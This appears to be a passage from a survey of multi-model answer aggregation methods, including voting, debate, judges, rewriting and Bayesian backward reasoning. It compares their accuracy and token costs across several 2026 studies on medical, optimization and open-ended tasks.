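On the medical entrance questions, the majority vote used 951 tokens per question, about a fifth as many as the repeated-sample vote or MA-PoP. The two-round all-to-all debate used 7,002.

Total tokens can misrepresent the price, because many providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The debate read 5,621 tokens and wrote 1,381, while the repeated-sample vote read 2,166 and wrote 2,687. If a written token costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a read token, this debate is cheaper than the vote. Longer debates lose that advantage as the agents read and write more in each round.

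### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

Zhang and colleagues' comparison leaves out two rules that suit open-ended tasks. In one, a judge picks one of the answers, and in the other, a model writes a new answer from them. Maryanskyy and colleagues tested both on 42 tasks, including coding, fiction, policy and summaries. Their main team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the "vote", each agent named the best of the three answers. They scored each system by how often its answer beat a single answer from Opus.

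| Team and rule | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, separate judges | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges pick | 81.0% | 61.1% | 2.5 |
| Mixed team, agents vote | 49.6% | 50.6% | 1.9 |
| Mixed team, Claude Sonnet rewrites | 17.9% | 31.2% | 1.9 |
| Three copies of Opus, judges pick | 51.2% | 50.0% | 2.0 |
| Opus, Gemini and Claude Haiku, judges pick | 92.9% | 72.6% | 1.0 |

Picking's lead over voting shrinks from 31 points to about 10 when measured by the separate judges, whose figures are more reliable. Those figures come from only two judges, because a third rated 99.6% of its comparisons as ties. The main team's win rate also varied among the original judges, from 59.5% to 95.8%.

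The surprising result for the cheaper team, which replaced GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Haiku, came from an unplanned analysis. The researchers suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise. The judges may also have preferred one of the other two models' answers.

*Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) proposes a check for that possibility, counting a judge as useful only if it beats always taking the best single model's answer. Maryanskyy and colleagues compared their systems only with Opus. If GPT-5.4 or Gemini was better than Opus on these tasks, always using that model might have done as well as the judges. The researchers leave this comparison to future work.

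A judge has little advantage over a majority vote when answers can be counted. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compared ways of ending a debate. With seven agents drawn from Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, a judge tied with a majority vote on two of four tests, scored 0.2 and 1.2 points lower on the other two, and used more than twice as many tokens.

*SLMJury* (2026) compared rules for combining the judgments of small models that were grading answers. The best three-model vote was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single model. Every debate scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member. The paper attributes the small gain from voting to errors the best models share.

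Rewriting worked better in another study than it did for Maryanskyy and colleagues. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) compared two rewriting methods on the same candidate answers. Direct fusion wrote the final answer directly from the candidates. The Council method first had an analyst list their claims, agreements and conflicts, and it scored 1.87 points higher (95% interval 0.33 to 3.48). Both methods still lost much of what only one model contributed. When only one candidate met a grading criterion, the final answer met it 51.1% of the time with the Council method and 43.7% with direct fusion.

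*Compute as Teacher* (2025) found that rewriting beat every selection method it tested on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions, and roughly matched the best methods on MATH-500. All the candidates came from one model, so the result supports rewriting more than it supports mixing models. It also shows that rewriting does not always ruin good answers, so Maryanskyy and colleagues' result may depend on their prompt, rewriting model or judges.

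### Debate against a judge on optimization problems

Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, compared debate with judges on a task where agents can test their work. The agents turn a description of a practical problem, such as planning production at the lowest cost, into equations and a program that solves them. An answer counts as right if its cost or profit is within 5% of the reference value.

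The Agora-Opt system has one team built on GPT-4o and another on DeepSeek-V3. Each team writes the equations and the program, then runs the program and fixes any errors. If the two results differ, or if either program fails, the teams debate for up to three rounds. In each round, both teams read both solutions, look for mistakes, and revise and rerun their programs. If they still disagree after the last round, the system takes the solution that changed least in that round.

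In one problem, the task was to find the lowest cost of mixing two brands of paint. DeepSeek's team allowed fractions of a can and got $68.06, while GPT-4o's team required whole cans and got $78.00. In the first round, each team adopted the other's approach, so they still disagreed. By the third round, both had correctly settled on whole cans.

The researchers compared the debate with having a judge pick one of the teams' solutions. They tried two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and GenPRM, which was trained to grade the steps of such solutions.

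| Test | GPT-4o team | DeepSeek-V3 team | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | GenPRM as judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexLP | 79.3% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| IndustryOR | 60.0% | 71.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| OPT-Principled | 32.0% | 63.0% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |

On IndustryOR and OPT-Principled, both judges did worse than always taking the DeepSeek team's solution. The debate beat the better team on all three tests, but its lead on ComplexLP was only two of 111 problems.

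On OPT-Principled, Lin and colleagues sorted the problems by which teams were right before the debate.

| Teams right at first | Share of problems | Right after debate | Right with GenPRM | Right with DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Only one | 30% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| Neither | 34% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 70% | 59% | 52% |

A perfect judge choosing between the two teams' answers would have scored 66%, because both teams were wrong on the other 34%. The debate scored 70% by solving some of those problems, which account for 8 points of its 11-point lead over GenPRM. This is one of the clearest cases of a debate exceeding the limit for rules that pick an existing answer. However, the breakdown implies that the teams scored 42% and 60% alone, while the main comparison gives 32% and 63%.

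The debate also had help that the judges may have lacked. Agora-Opt keeps separate memories of past solutions, program fixes and debates. Without the memory of debates, it scored 80.2%, 72.0% and 67.0% on the three tests, still at least as good as either judge. With the memory of program fixes also removed, it scored 76.6%, 64.0% and 59.0%, no better than GenPRM on any test. According to the paper, the judges' candidates came from teams with the memory of solutions, but there is no mention of the memory of fixes, so it is unclear which version makes the fair comparison.

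The experiment also had no control in which each team revised its own work without seeing the other's. Rerunning and correcting a program might solve some problems without any exchange of ideas. The results support revising answers when there is a way to test them, but they don't separate the benefit of a second model from the benefit of further attempts.

### Settling disagreements by reasoning backwards

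When agents disagree, a vote or a judge can repeat an error that most of them share. Ken Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add an estimate from backward reasoning in *Bayesian Backward Reasoning as a Label-Free Anchor for Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. In diagnosis, an agent normally reads a patient's symptoms and names a disease. Backward reasoning instead estimates how likely each disease is to produce those symptoms, and combines this with how common the disease is among patients with that background.

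Suppose a patient's background makes disease A 70% likely and disease B 30%, and the patient's symptoms occur in 10% of A cases and 60% of B cases. Multiplying the two probabilities for each disease gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for A and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B, so the probability of B is 0.18 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 72%. An agent that focused on the background might have chosen A.

The method combines this estimate with the agents' answers in three steps:

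1. Measure how far each agent's probabilities are from the backward estimate.
2. Average the agents' probabilities, giving more weight to agents that are closer to it.
3. Combine the average with the backward estimate in a log-linear pool, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

None of these steps needs labelled cases. The researchers tested the method on a fixed set of 2,000 artificial patient cases with 49 possible diseases, leaving out cases with incomplete results. Each pool was one model with five different prompts, so the test did not mix model families. The table covers only the cases where the five prompts did not all give the same answer.

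| Model | Majority vote | Average of probabilities | Better of two judges | With backward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 45.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 52.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 46.2% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.1% | 49.7% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GLM-4 32B | 40.8% | 40.2% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.9% | 48.4% | 45.2% | 52.3% |

The full method beat the best of seven voting rules by 1.2 to 4.7 points on these cases, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points on all cases. Simply averaging the probabilities also beat the majority vote with four of the five models. Zhang and colleagues did not include averaging in their comparison.

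The backward estimate was usually less accurate than the agents' average, but it helped because its mistakes were different. When it and the majority vote were both wrong, their answers were the same disease only 20% to 41% of the time. An extra answer from the same model with a neutral prompt repeated the majority's mistake 59% to 77% of the time. Replacing the backward estimate with that extra answer lowered accuracy with all five models, so the gain did not come only from adding another answer.

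The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, and evidence whose probability a model can estimate under each answer. Diagnosis fits these conditions well, but many questions do not. No one has yet tested whether the method would also help a mixed pool, whose members already make somewhat different mistakes.

### Needs, costs and strengths of each rule

Token counts in the table are per question for Zhang and colleagues' five small models on the medical entrance test.

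| Rule | What it needs | Cost | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | Labelled questions to identify it | One answer | One model is much stronger than the rest |
| Majority vote | Answers that a program can match | One answer per model; 951 tokens | Models of similar accuracy, when cost matters |
| Repeated-sample vote | Answers that a program can match | Five answers per model; 4,853 tokens | Answers that vary between attempts |
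| Optimal Weight | Each model's accuracy, measured or estimated | Same answers as a vote | Models of unequal accuracy with little overlap in errors |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | Many questions that every model has answered | Five answers per model; 4,851 tokens | Models of unequal accuracy, when there are no labels |
| Debate | Agents that can recognise a better argument or test a solution | 6,386 to 23,095 tokens | Programs that agents can run, or evidence split between agents |
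| Judge picks an answer | A judge that beats always using the best member | All the answers, plus the judge's reading | Open-ended tasks with one outstanding answer |
| Model writes a new answer | A writer that keeps the good points and drops the errors | All the answers, plus one or more further responses | Long answers in which each model adds something |
| MA-PoP | Fixed options, a separate scoring model and labelled questions (245 here) | Five answers per model; 4,862 tokens | Multiple choice with a few models of similar accuracy |
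| Backward reasoning | Fixed options and evidence with estimable probabilities | One answer per agent, plus two further model steps | Diagnosis cases on which the agents disagree |
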